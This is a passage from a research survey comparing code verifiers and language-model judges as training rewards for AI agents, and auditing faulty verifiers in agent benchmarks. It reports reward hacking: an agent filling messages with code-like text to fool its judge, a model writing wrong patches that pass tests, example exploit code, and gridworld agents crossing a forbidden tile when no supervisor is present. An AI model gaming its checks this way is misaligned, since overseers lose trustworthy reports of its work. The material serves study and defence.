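If neither event has happened yet, the machine stays in Start. The question mark stands for a single command that moves the file straight into the archive. The sentence doesn't specify whether this is allowed, and in ordinary code the order of two `if` lines might decide it without anybody noticing. A reward machine has to define a move for every combination of facts, so its author has to decide whether to allow the command.

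*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates instructions into reward machines. A language model writes the propositions for an environment and then one machine for each task. A model that interprets images determines which propositions hold at each moment. In 114 of 120 runs, 10 for each of 12 tasks, the generated machine was equivalent to one written by an expert. The other six machines were malformed. When the language model received the expert's propositions and wrote only the machine, it succeeded in all 120 runs.

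This is a much better result than the verifiers in *Veritas* achieved, but the instructions were much easier to translate. A typical one was "Pick up the red box, then the green box, then the blue box", which states the order and involves no hidden policy. All six failures were of a kind that a program can detect, which would not be true of a well-formed machine that encoded the wrong task. The learning experiments used the experts' machines, so they don't show how well agents learn from generated ones.

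Even a correct machine depends on its propositions being judged correctly. In one task, a robot had to close a drawer and a window and then lock both. It succeeded in 53% of attempts when trained with labels from the image model, and in 97% when trained with correct labels and the same machine. The image model was least reliable at recognising whether the drawer and the window were closed, which again depends on where the threshold is drawn.

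## Does a judge that reads the rule in plain language do better than code?

Instead of translating the rule into code, a developer can use a model judge, a language model that reads the task statement and a record of the attempt and returns a score. In the parcel task, a judge probably wouldn't count setting the parcel gently on the floor as dropping it, even without a height threshold. But it might score the same attempt differently the next time.

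### The arguments for language and for code

In *The End of Reward Engineering*, Su, Sun and Yu (2026) argue generally for specifying rewards in natural language, because translating human intent into numbers is "inherently lossy". An instruction such as "collaborate efficiently" covers sensible division of work, smooth handovers and recovery from failure, and a weighted sum of a few measurements loses most of that. A language model can also apply common sense about physics and social norms, and people who don't read code can check the instruction. But in their main proposal a language model turns the instruction into reward code, so intent is still translated into numbers. They also concede that different models may turn the same sentence into substantially different rewards.

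Wang and colleagues, who built the environment generator Agent World Model, argue more directly for a judge. They consider it fragile to rely on code alone, because doing so assumes that a designer can specify success perfectly and that the state always reveals it. They point out that developers had to revise well-known benchmarks, including τ²-bench, to correct wrong verdicts. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) found that the official rules of web-agent benchmarks recognised only 55.9% of the runs that experts had labelled successful. One rule rejected a successful run because its answer did not exactly match "Acadia National Park". However, a run that the rules accepted was more likely to be a real success than one that a judge accepted.

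The case for code is that it gives repeatable verdicts and can read the real state of an application. *GUI-GENESIS* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that rebuilds phone apps as small web apps for training, argues that code reading an app's internal state gives the same reward every time, costs nothing per verdict and can't misread a screenshot. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which covers desktop software, adds that a judge's verdicts depend on the wording of its prompt and are hard to audit. A judge looking at a screenshot of a spreadsheet could mistake two values typed into one cell for values in adjacent cells, but code can read the cells.

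These arguments don't separate how the rule is written from what evidence the scorer uses. Code usually reads the database, while a judge usually reads a transcript or looks at screenshots. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) shows how much this difference in evidence matters. Of 1,730 failed τ²-bench runs, 616 ended with the agent claiming to have completed an action, such as a refund, that had not happened. When five judges tried to tell these runs from real successes, the best AUROC was 0.65. AUROC here is the probability that a judge rates a random false claim as more doubtful than a random success, so guessing would give 0.5. Even judges with the full task specification did no better, because confident closing language made them more likely to believe the agent.

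### The comparison in Agent World Model

Wang and colleagues compared three sources of reward for training:

- **Judge alone.** A language model reads the record of the attempt.
- **Code alone.** A program compares the database before and after the attempt and checks the final answer. It gives 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise.
- **Judge with evidence.** The program reports what changed in the database, and GPT-5 reads this report together with the record of the attempt and written criteria for success and failure. A completed task earns 1, a partially completed one 0.1 and anything else 0.

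The table shows the results for models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. All scores are percentages, and the τ²-bench scores are for single attempts. MCP-Universe tests agents on real tool servers.

| Model | Reward in training | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Untrained | 54.92 | 15.83 | 6.15 |
| | Judge alone | 51.92 | 15.65 | 6.70 |
| | Code alone | 55.66 | 14.93 | 6.15 |
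| | Judge with evidence | 64.50 | 22.57 | 6.70 |
| 8B | Untrained | 53.83 | 26.44 | 6.70 |
| | Judge alone | 55.46 | 26.44 | 10.62 |
| | Code alone | 60.00 | 29.59 | 5.59 |
| | Judge with evidence | 65.94 | 33.45 | 11.17 |
| 14B | Untrained | 61.25 | 36.69 | 8.38 |
| | Judge alone | 65.44 | 31.03 | 10.62 |
| | Code alone | 65.04 | 29.50 | 8.38 |
| | Judge with evidence | 70.18 | 39.03 | 12.29 |

The judge with evidence gave the best result at every model size and on every test, apart from one tie. On τ²-bench, the 14B model got worse when trained with the judge or code alone, and improved only with the two combined. The price was modest, about $1.80 per training step of up to 1,024 attempts.

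Wang and colleagues also conclude that code alone beats a judge alone, but their results support this only weakly. Code alone was ahead in only three of the nine comparisons (BFCLv3 at the two smaller sizes and τ²-bench at 8B). The comparison was also unequal, because the judge, when used alone, never saw the database. Part of the combination's lead could come from the 0.1 it gave for partial completion, which code alone didn't give.

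### How often the judge changes its mind

Wang and colleagues measured how stable the judge with evidence is by having three models judge the same 100 attempts five times each. GPT-5.1 changed its verdict at least once on 9.2% of the attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 18.0% and Qwen3.5 on 23.7%. Two GPT-5.1 verdicts on the same attempt agreed 95.5% of the time. These two rates for GPT-5.1 imply that a single verdict differs from the majority of five in about 2.7% of cases.

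This rate is low, but GRPO can amplify the errors. If all 16 attempts in a group fail and the judge accepts one of them by chance, that attempt gets an advantage of +3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26. Code always gives the same verdict on the same evidence. However, the test had no human labels, so it measured consistency, not accuracy. A judge that repeated the same mistake five times would have a flip rate of zero, and so would faulty code.

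Averaging several judgments removes some of the noise. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, had a model grade pairs of attempts at command-line tasks, one successful and one failed. With one evaluation per pair, the model gave the successful attempt the higher score in 74.7% of pairs. Averaging 16 evaluations raised this to 77.4%, and combining three criteria gave 78.3%. The model still ranked more than a fifth of the pairs wrongly, presumably because it repeats many of its errors across evaluations.

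### When the transcript and the database disagree

Wang and colleagues describe a case in which code alone would have been too rigid. An agent tried to create a routine, but the database looked the same before and after because of a fault in the environment. Code that checked for a new record would have rejected the attempt. The judge accepted it because the transcript showed that the request had succeeded.

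In another case, a misleading tool error led the agent to create a duplicate of an existing event and then add a session to the wrong event. The tool calls themselves succeeded, so a judge that read only the transcript could have accepted the attempt. The code check showed that the intended event had not changed, and the judge that was given this evidence rejected the attempt.

In both cases the code reported that an expected change was missing, and the judge had to decide whether to believe it. The judge's prompt defines a completed task as one that the database confirms, but it also warns the judge not to "fully rely" on the verification results. *Veritas*, by contrast, ranks evidence from the state above the transcript, so a verifier that followed this ranking might well have rejected both attempts.

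The judge's decision to accept the routine is also debatable. The verdict was right if the task was only to make sure that the routine existed, but if the task was to create one and the routine already existed at the start, the judge gave credit for the starting state.

Letting the judge overrule code is most useful when the environment is unreliable. In Agent World Model, about 4% of training attempts ran into environment errors. When the database is reliable, the option to overrule code mostly gives the judge more chances to be wrong.

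### Better code changes the result

Code did better than a judge in a second training comparison. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter phone agent with GRPO on AndroidWorld, a benchmark that includes code for checking each task. They compared this code with a judge that saw the agent's actions and screenshots, and tried three language models as the judge. In the table, precision is the share of accepted attempts that had succeeded, and recall is the share of successful attempts that the scorer accepted. The second column gives the trained agent's best success rate on the easy tasks, averaged over three runs.

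| Reward in training | Agent's success | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 54.6% | 94.6% | 98.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.4% | 92.2% | 86.9% | 93.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.6% | 88.8% | 93.7% | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 39.9% | 88.8% | 80.2% | 93.6% |

The comparison somewhat favours code, because the code that gave the rewards in training also scored the final test. An agent that had learned to exploit errors in the code would have benefited from them again in the test. But the code was also the most accurate of the four when checked against human labels, so its lead is probably at least partly real.

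GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL were equally accurate as judges, but GPT-5.2 rejected more correct work and Qwen2.5-VL accepted more wrong work, for example by overlooking that a task asked for the "nearest" car park. The agent trained with GPT-5.2 did slightly better, which suggests that false acceptances do more harm. The evidence is weak, since the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training.

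*OpenComputer* gives a more direct comparison with human judgment, though it measures verdicts rather than training. On 120 completed tasks, the code's verdict matched the human verdict on 113, while the verdict of a judge that looked at screenshots matched on 95. The choice of tasks helped the code, because Wei and colleagues had excluded 17 tasks with requirements that code couldn't check reliably, such as that an arrow in a diagram connects two particular boxes.

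Wei and colleagues had also used a judge to improve the code. They ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and found 159 on which the code and the judge disagreed. They traced 76 of these to errors in the code, and their system repaired 68. On the 120 tasks with human labels, the repairs raised the code's agreement with people from 85.2% to 94.1%. The judge agreed with people on 79%, less than the code did even before the repairs. In this design the judge helps debug the code, but the reward still comes from code and stays repeatable.

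Code quality probably explains much of the difference from Agent World Model. AndroidWorld's checks require engineering for each task, and *OpenComputer* tests its verifiers against the real applications. In Agent World Model, GPT-5 wrote the verification code for thousands of tasks, and the environments themselves contained faults.

### What agreement doesn't prove

Cao, Ran and colleagues compared their code rewards with the verdicts of a vision-model judge that looks at the screen. They selected 2,000 final states, half of which the judge had accepted and half rejected. The code reward was between 0 and 0.6 for 75% of the rejected states and above 0.8 for more than 75% of the accepted ones. The researchers take this as evidence that the code's logic matches what the screen shows.

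Their own example of a reward function shows why this test can miss a fault. The task is to order a beef burger without onions, and with equal weights the formula amounts to:

```
reward = 0.5 * cart.has("burger") + 0.5 * (not cart.has("onion"))
```

A burger with onions earns 0.5. An empty cart also earns 0.5, because it contains no onions. A judge would reject both, and a reward of 0.5 counts as agreement with a rejection. The comparison would therefore not show that the code gives half the reward to an agent that does nothing.

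The judge and the reward function can also agree because they share a mistake. The same model builds the app and writes both the reward function and its test, so the same misunderstanding can affect the reward and the screen, which is all the judge sees. Human labels on the 2,000 states would have helped to detect such errors, but the comparison has none.

The two methods also disagree more than the 2,000 states suggest. On 149 test tasks in the rebuilt apps, the judge put the best agent's success rate at 71.81%, while the code gave full reward on only 48.99%. People who watched the same agent in the real apps put its success rate at 42.28%, which suggests that the judge was too lenient. In one ride-booking task, it missed that the agent had chosen the wrong intermediate stops.

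Yet the choice of reward hardly affected training. Agents trained with code rewards succeeded on 63 of the 149 real tasks (42.28%), and agents trained with the judge's rewards succeeded on 62 (41.61%). Cao, Ran and colleagues say the gap confirms that code gives a better training signal, but a difference of one task is too small to show that.

### An agent that exploited its judge

Tests of a judge's accuracy normally use attempts by agents that never trained against that judge. *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which an agent did. The benchmark simulates a phone with apps for email, messages and calendars, and its verifier compares the agent's changes with a reference solution. Code checks exact fields, such as which email the agent replied to, and the order and timing of actions. A judge compares free text, such as the content of the reply.

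On 450 attempts that people had labelled, the combined verifier matched the labels 98% of the time, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were correct. When the same language model judged whole attempts with the same criteria in its prompt, it matched the labels only 72% of the time, and 53% of the attempts it accepted were correct.

When Froger and colleagues used an early version of the combined verifier as a training reward, the agent learned to exploit it in the search tasks. The only change to check in these tasks is the agent's final message to the user, so the reward depends almost entirely on the judge. The agent filled its message with increasingly complex text that looked like code and contained no meaningful answer. This overwhelmed the judge, which accepted the message.

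Froger and colleagues fixed this by adding a check on message style that doesn't depend on the task. They report that it prevented further reward hacking in follow-up experiments. But the new check also relies on a language model, so an agent may still find text that passes both. For short factual answers, code could require the correct name to appear in the message. That would reject the meaningless text, though an agent could then list every plausible name.

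### Dividing the rules between them

Code is the better choice when the environment records the relevant fact in a definite form. This covers amounts, identities, deadlines, whether a booking exists, and the arithmetic of partial credit. In the parcel task, a judge has no advantage in counting 50 steps or choosing the highest stage.

Code works less well when the agent can meet a requirement in many ways. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested a set of coded rules on recorded attempts with known faults. The rules caught every fault of four types but none of the other two types. Another rule, which required a fixed sequence of tool calls, caught all 50 cases where the agent called the wrong tool, but also flagged 27 of 47 attempts that the task's own checker had passed.

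A judge is suited to checking requirements such as a clear explanation, an honest report or an arrow that connects the right boxes. It should get a narrow question and the relevant facts. *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses exact matching where the reference tool call and answer remain valid, and otherwise asks a small judge model about a single behaviour. In the earlier task about delivering audio clips, code could extract the rejected tool call from the log, and a judge could then decide whether the agent had reported it truthfully.

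The designer must also decide whose verdict is final when the code and the judge disagree. If the code can veto the judge, a fooled judge can't award credit for a booking that doesn't exist, but an error in the code can still reject correct work. Agent World Model lets the judge overrule the code, so the judge can accept correct work that the code wrongly rejected, but a fooled judge can also award credit for work that wasn't done. A veto seems the safer default where the code has passed careful tests, especially if false acceptances do more harm in training than false rejections.

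Requiring more approvals still trades recall for precision. Wang, Gu and colleagues combined six judging methods that all used GPT-5-mini. Requiring at least three approvals gave 90.0% precision and 93.3% recall. Requiring five raised precision to 95.1% but cut recall to 67.4%.

Combining code with a judge cannot settle a question that the task statement leaves open. The verifier in *GAIA2* rejects a message sent through the Messages app if the reference solution used the Chats app, so its designers have to write tasks that leave little room for equivalent choices. The parcel task doesn't specify whether a fall from shoulder height into the bay counts as delivery. Code at least applies one reading to every attempt, while a judge may apply different readings to attempts in the same group.

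Suppose all four attempts in a GRPO group end with such a fall, and the judge gives two of them 1 and the other two 0. The first two then get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, although the agent did the same thing each time. If the verdicts vary at random, this only adds noise to training. But if the judge is more likely to accept an attempt whose final message reads "parcel delivered safely", training teaches the agent to write that message.

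## How common are mismatches in existing environments?

Nobody knows how many training environments contain a mismatch, because no audit has sampled them broadly. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which developers build to test models but sometimes also use for training. In several audits, between a quarter and a third of the tasks had a faulty verifier. The audits searched for different faults in different ways, so these similar figures aren't directly comparable.

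### The human screening of SWE-bench

An early large audit covered SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from 12 Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code. The verifier runs the tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix, so a different fix that is just as good can fail them.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 programmers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three people labelled each task, and the most severe label counted. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions, and 38.3% for vague descriptions. In one task, the tests passed only if the code gave a warning with exact wording that the bug report never mentioned. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks and drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

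Counting the most severe of three labels exaggerates the problem, and OpenAI says the filter is probably too strict. The screening also looked mainly for false negatives. The programmers had to rate whether the tests rejected valid solutions, but a free-text field was the only place to report tests that were easy to cheat.

### Testing official verifiers with damaged solutions

Zhang and colleagues, who built the *Veritas* harness for writing verifiers, needed to know which official verdicts they could trust. They ran the official verifiers on attempts whose quality they knew, such as the reference solution, an empty run and a reference solution with one step missing. They certified a task only if it passed up to five tests, which they call gates:

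1. The verifier accepts the reference solution.
2. The verifier accepts some attempts and rejects others, so it doesn't always give the same answer.
3. Deleting any one check from the verifier changes the verdict on at least one attempt.
4. Whenever a verdict contradicts what the researchers intended, a person decides whether the attempt or the verifier is at fault.
5. Three repeated runs give the same verdicts.

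The third gate tests whether the attempts are varied enough. In the parcel task, deleting the breakage line would change a verdict only if at least one attempt breaks the parcel. If the programmer had forgotten to write that line, there would be nothing to delete, but the fourth gate would expose the fault because an attempt that broke the parcel would earn an undeserved score.

Zhang and colleagues used all five gates on τ²-bench and SWE-bench Verified, and some of the gates or related methods elsewhere. The table shows the defects they confirmed by running an attempt.

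| Benchmark | Tasks tested | What counted as a defect | Tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | Accepts a wrong solution or rejects a correct one | 27 (33%) |
| DeepSWE | 106 | Gives full marks to the reference patch with one part removed | 36 (34%) |
| τ²-bench | 146 | Accepts a solution with a step missing or a value changed | 33 (23%) |
| τ²-bench | 146 | An empty run passes the database comparison | 24 (16%) |
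| MCP-Atlas | 500 | The model judge changes its verdict on identical input | 72 (14%) |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 | The model judge rejects a correct paraphrase | 47 (9%) |
| Terminal-Bench | 33 | Accepts a damaged result that breaks a requirement | 6 (18%) |
| TB-Science | 39 | Accepts a damaged result that breaks a requirement | 3 (8%) |

Agents' Last Exam is a set of difficult technical tasks, each with its own scoring program. An AI auditor read about 43,000 lines of this scoring code and reported 723 suspected defects. A second AI agent tried to refute each report, and 158 survived. The researchers then ran counterexamples for 70 of them. In 36 cases the scoring program gave the wrong score the auditor had predicted, and in 2 it didn't. Nearly all the others were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't earn full marks in the researchers' setup. The 36 confirmed defects affect 27 tasks.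 Including the reports that survived but were never confirmed would raise the total to 62 tasks.

One of these tasks involves processing customer transactions. Its verifier compares five totals but never checks which customer each transaction belongs to, so an agent can assign every transaction to "unknown customer" and get full marks. Another asks for a statistical analysis of survival times. Its verifier searches the text of the agent's script for five patterns but never runs the script. In simplified form, this would pass:

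```
if false:  ...                       # dead code: contains all five patterns
survival_times = random_numbers()    # replaces the real data
```

Errors also occur in the other direction. One verifier gives a score of 0 to standard commands for SLURM, a program that schedules jobs on computer clusters.

The DeepSWE figure is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues count any patch with a part removed as incomplete, but the task statement may not require that part. In their Terminal-Bench results, the official tests accepted 44 of 133 damaged or shortened solutions, and a manual review found that 34 of those 44 still met every requirement. A similar review of DeepSWE might well lower the count of 36.

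### Patches written to fool the tests

An attacker that studies the task can find weaknesses that random damage misses. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write incorrect patches that would still pass the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, it succeeded on 9 of 49 tasks in the first round. Two more rounds, in which it could learn from the test failures, brought the total to 14 tasks, or about 29%. Rajan also sampled 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a set of coding tasks for training, and gave the model one try at each. The tests accepted the incorrect patch on 4 of the 16 tasks that gave a clear result.

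The 25% for R2E-Gym is a rough estimate because it comes from 16 tasks, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 50%. The SWE-bench sample covers only two of the 12 projects, astropy and Django. In both audits, an attack counts as a success if the patch passes the tests. The assumption that the patch is wrong rests largely on the instructions given to the model that wrote it.

Rajan then took 134 published submissions to SWE-bench Verified and compared their scores on the 14 weak tasks with their scores on the 35 sound ones. Among tasks that people had rated as equally difficult, success rates were 14 percentage points higher on the weak tasks. Without the adjustment for difficulty, the gap was almost 26 points. This is consistent with models getting credit for wrong patches, but Rajan didn't inspect the submitted patches, and the weak tasks may be easier in ways the ratings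 don't capture.

The reported confidence interval for the gap, 11.8 to 16.5 points, is also too narrow. It treats the 134 submissions as independent, although they all cover the same 49 tasks. For a single model that solves half of them, the margin of error is about 30 points either way. Adding models does little to reduce this margin, because the tasks stay the same.

Rajan also tried to strengthen the tests of 11 faulty tasks. A language model wrote new tests to catch the wrong patches, and a model judge read each test and assessed whether it would work. Based on these assessments, the new tests repaired 10 of the 11 tasks. But when Rajan ran eight of the approved tests, six rejected the correct solution. One expected a Django function to decode special characters, but the function encodes them.

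Rajan therefore added a step that ran every new test on the correct solution before the judge saw the test. Of the 105 tests with a clear result, the correct solution failed 65 (61.9%). Discarding those tests without replacement would have left only 3 of the 11 tasks repaired. When the model could try again, the number rose to 9, and a plain request for more tests worked as well as an elaborate one. Even 9 may be too high, because the judge still decided, without running anything, whether the remaining tests would catch the wrong patches.

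### Correct work that failed

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) logged 28 defects while building and auditing the verifiers for ReviveBench, the benchmark in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*. Of these, 24 made a verifier reject correct work and 2 made one accept wrong work. The benchmark has 23 tasks in which agents restore software that no longer runs or rebuild an engineering program from its specification. The defects were found over the history of the project, so we can't infer from them what share of the tasks was faulty.

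The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one case. One way they discovered their mistakes was to solve each case exactly as the specification prescribed and check whether the result met the passing threshold. Four thresholds were too strict for the prescribed method to meet, which comparing the reference with itself would never have revealed.

Another clue was that several models failed in the same way. Three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that contradicted the reference, which included a scale factor that the specification never defined. Such agreement is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the reference is wrong. In another case, four programs agreed on an area that differed from the correct reference. The benchmark had repaired a self-intersecting shape before measuring it, but the grading code had not.

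There were only two false positives, but both were serious. In one, the verifier gave full marks if at least 90% of the cases passed. The task had 13 circuit designs, and 12 of 13 is 92%, so 12 correct designs earned full marks even if the verifier had proved the thirteenth wrong. The other was in a task to write a program that simulates fluid flow. The verifier relied on the program's own report of its divergence, a measure of whether the simulated flow conserves fluid. A 134-line program that simulated nothing could pass every check by copying formulas from the specification and reporting a divergence of zero. Liu and colleagues had to withdraw an earlier claim that passing this task proved a model could write a real solver.

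### Why the rates can't be averaged

Because the audits of SWE-bench Verified all concern the same benchmark, they show how much the audit method matters. Another such audit, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. In 35.5% of the tasks the tests required unstated implementation details, in 18.8% they checked features that the description didn't mention, and 5.1% had other faults.

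| Audit | Tasks | What counted as a defect | Tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | About 130 | Tests accept the reference patch with one line removed | 0, apart from two tasks with unstable verdicts |
| Earlier audit cited by Zhang and colleagues | 500 | Tests accept a wrong patch | 26 (5.2%) |
| Rajan, first round | 49 | Tests accept a patch written to fool them | 9 (18.4%) |
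| Rajan, three rounds | 49 | Tests accept a patch written to fool them | 14 (28.5%) |
| OpenAI | 138 that o3 often failed | Tests or description make correct work likely to fail | 82 (59.4%) |

Averaging these rows would not be meaningful, because they measure different things on differently selected tasks. The damaged reference patches mostly show that the tests detect when a needed line is missing, whereas Rajan's attacker looked for anything the tests don't check. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, which raises the share of unfair tests in its sample. If all the other tasks were fair, the 82 faulty tasks would be 16.4% of the full benchmark of 500.

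Two audits of WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks in a web browser, reached very different results because they looked for different errors. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) checked only verdicts of failure. Across five benchmarks, 15.3% of these verdicts were wrong, but none of the 24 from WorkArena were. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, looked for incorrect work that passed. In each test run, the agent filled in a form correctly but also changed a field that the task hadn't mentioned. WorkArena's verifier accepted all 36 runs that gave a usable result.

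Abrich chose these edits after reading the verifier's code, so the result of 36 out of 36 shows that the loophole exists but doesn't measure how common such loopholes are. Counting tasks can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. In AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, Abrich found six tasks that accepted a duplicate action, but they came from two templates with three variants each.

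Even auditors who look at the same tasks can disagree. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* used an automatic filter to flag 286 of the 731 tasks in another coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. AI agents supervised by researchers then judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The two groups differed most on tests that let incomplete solutions pass, which the agents named as the problem in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks and the engineers in 9.4%.

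The measured rate of false positives also depends on how they are defined. A common method counts solutions that pass the original tests but fail a stricter set. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) checked 2,821 such solutions and found that only 48% were actually wrong. The rest included acceptable programs that the stricter tests wrongly rejected.

### Too lenient or too strict?

Most of these audits were set up to find only one of the two errors, so they can't show which is more common. Even the gates in *Veritas* favour finding false positives. If a reference solution fails, Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to their own setup and exclude the task. On Terminal-Bench, this removed 22 of 66 tasks, and any false negatives among them went uncounted.

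Their audit of Agents' Last Exam gives a fairer comparison, because the auditor looked both for verifiers that were too lenient and for ones that were too strict. In the 158 reports that survived attempts to refute them, the auditor judged the verifier too lenient in 91, too strict in 29 and missing a required check in 19. The others concerned crashes or inconsistent results. Most of these reports are unconfirmed, but they suggest that official verifiers, which are mostly handwritten, tend to be too lenient.

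Verifiers written by language models seem to err the other way, by rejecting correct work. Zhang and colleagues compared seven general-purpose harnesses on Terminal-Bench, and the resulting verifiers accepted only 30% to 42% of the reference solutions, counting a missing verdict as a rejection. Rajan's generated tests also mostly rejected correct work. ReviveBench falls between the two groups because its developers used an AI coding assistant throughout the project.

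*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies and concludes that the direction of error depends on what a verifier checks and who built it. Programs that check mathematical answers mostly reject correct work, for example because they fail to match equal answers that are written differently. Model judges more often accept wrong work. The survey also says that tests written by models mostly reject correct work, but its evidence is Rajan's 61.9% figure, so this isn't independent support.

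Part of the difference may come from how developers discover errors. When a verifier rejects correct work, somebody may investigate the failure, as happened with ReviveBench, but a run in which it accepts wrong work looks like a success. Over time, repairs would then remove more false negatives than false positives.

Automatic generation may have the same effect in a single step. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a procedure in which an agent edits the solution or the verifier until the solution passes. This removes verifiers that reject their own reference solution but leaves those that accept too much. The environments used in training could therefore be too lenient even if most first drafts are too strict. None of these audits tested this or measured, in a large set of generated environments, how often the task statement and reward function conflict when one model writes both.

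### Which faults the audits found

Nearly all the confirmed false positives come from missing or weak checks. For example, one AppWorld task asks the agent to send payment requests to coworkers who still owe money for a dinner. An agent that sends the last request twice still passes because no test counts the requests. Abrich added a count to the tests for both faulty templates. The revised tests rejected all six runs with a duplicate and accepted all six correct runs.

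Credit for the starting state was also fairly common in one benchmark, τ²-bench. In 24 of the 146 tasks tested, an empty run passes the database comparison because the reference solution leaves the database unchanged, presumably because the agent should refuse the customer's request. In 23 of these tasks, or 16% of those tested, the verifier checks nothing else, so an agent that sends no messages gets full marks.

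WorkArena's loophole resembles the faults at the end of an episode. While the agent fills in a form, a script on the page sets a warning flag if a field outside the task changes. Submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag before the verifier can read it. Checking the flag after every entry helps, unless the agent fills in an extra text field last. The script detects that change only when the agent clicks elsewhere, and the next click submits the form. In a small test, storing the flag outside the page fixed the problem.

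The nearest example of a partial-credit mismatch is the 90% rule in ReviveBench, which gave full marks to incomplete work. None of the audits counted reward tiers that are added together by mistake, rewards that repeat at every step, or failures confused with expired time limits. Most of the audited verifiers run once, at the end, and either pass or fail the attempt, so such faults have few chances to occur. They have many more chances in an environment that rewards each step, but there is no estimate of how often they occur.

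## What does training on a mismatched reward do to a model?

A faulty reward function doesn't always produce a faulty model. In audits, Rajan found that about a quarter of the sampled coding tasks accepted a wrong patch, but didn't train a model on them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* describes training on simpler tasks with faulty tests, which did surprisingly little harm. Faults that a model can exploit in the same way on every task have had much worse effects.

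### Leaky tests that nobody planted

The study used MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which later added about 105 tests per exercise. It trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on the same 250 exercises for 400 steps. The only difference was that one copy earned reward for passing the original, leaky tests and the other for passing the extra tests. The study repeated this comparison with five random seeds. It was preregistered, meaning that the main question and the criterion for answering it were recorded before training began. The question was whether the copy trained on the leaky tests would score at least 1.5 percentage points lower than the other on exercises outside the training set, as measured by the extra tests.

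Both copies of the model improved by two to three points on unseen MBPP exercises. The copy trained on the extra tests finished 0.20 points ahead, but the 90% confidence interval, from −0.42 to +0.74, includes zero. The leaky tests mainly distorted the training log, raising the average reward by 8.37 points, so anyone who judged the model by its training reward would have overrated it.

About 15% of the rewarded programs in the leaky version, the 2,821 mentioned earlier, passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Only an estimated 48% of these were truly wrong, which implies that roughly 7% of all rewarded programs in that version were truly wrong. Under the study's first set of rules, the share of the 2,821 counted as wrong was 68.84%. Later revisions excused programs that had failed because of a faulty extra test, an invalid input, a different convention or a time limit, and the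 share fell to 59.91% and finally to 47.57%. Each revision could only excuse programs, so the last figure is the most cautious. It is still imprecise (the 95% interval runs from 36% to 61%) because the wrong programs cluster in a few exercises.

Training reinforced some of these programs. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so only false positives had a positive advantage. Yet false positives didn't grow as a share of the rewarded programs. Their share didn't grow over 800 steps in two other small models either, although for one of them the test could easily have missed a modest rise.

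The model seems to have kept making mistakes it already made before training, rather than learning to look for gaps in the tests. The study sampled untrained models on 11 persistent faults and kept the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On nine of the faults, these programs produced the typical wrong output at least as often as the trained models' programs did. On the fault that was rewarded most often, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on one trick.

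The average could conceal damage on particular exercises. On unseen exercises whose original tests were leaky, the copy trained on the extra tests was 1.60 points ahead. With a second model, the corresponding copy was 1.39 points behind, so whether the average hides such damage remains unresolved. The models were also small and the programs short, so the result is limited evidence about large agents working on long tasks.

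### Faults that work again and again

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) studied deliberate faults in reward functions. They adapted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzle worlds from 2017, so that language models could play them as text. Some of these worlds have a visible reward, which is used in training, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted. In Boat Race, the agent earns visible reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, while the hidden reward measures progress around the track. In Absent Supervisor, a short path leads through a forbidden tile. The hidden reward always penalises entering this tile, but the visible reward does so only when a supervisor is present.

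Çağatan and Zhao trained four models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, all four scored near the bottom on both rewards. In Boat Race, the 7B and 14B models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow, which earned about 22 in visible reward and about 0 in hidden reward. In Absent Supervisor, the two successful 7B runs reached about 25 in visible reward and 10 in hidden reward, and the 14B model reached about 40 and 25. The larger model became better at reaching the goal, but the gap between its visible and hidden rewards was still about 15 points.

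Several remedies failed. Giving credit for individual steps, prompting the model to explore and showing it more of its own history all led to the same shortcut in Absent Supervisor. A small bonus for varied output changed nothing, and a larger one made the text incoherent. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration, since the models were competent enough to find a nearby reward at once and never tried the safer route.

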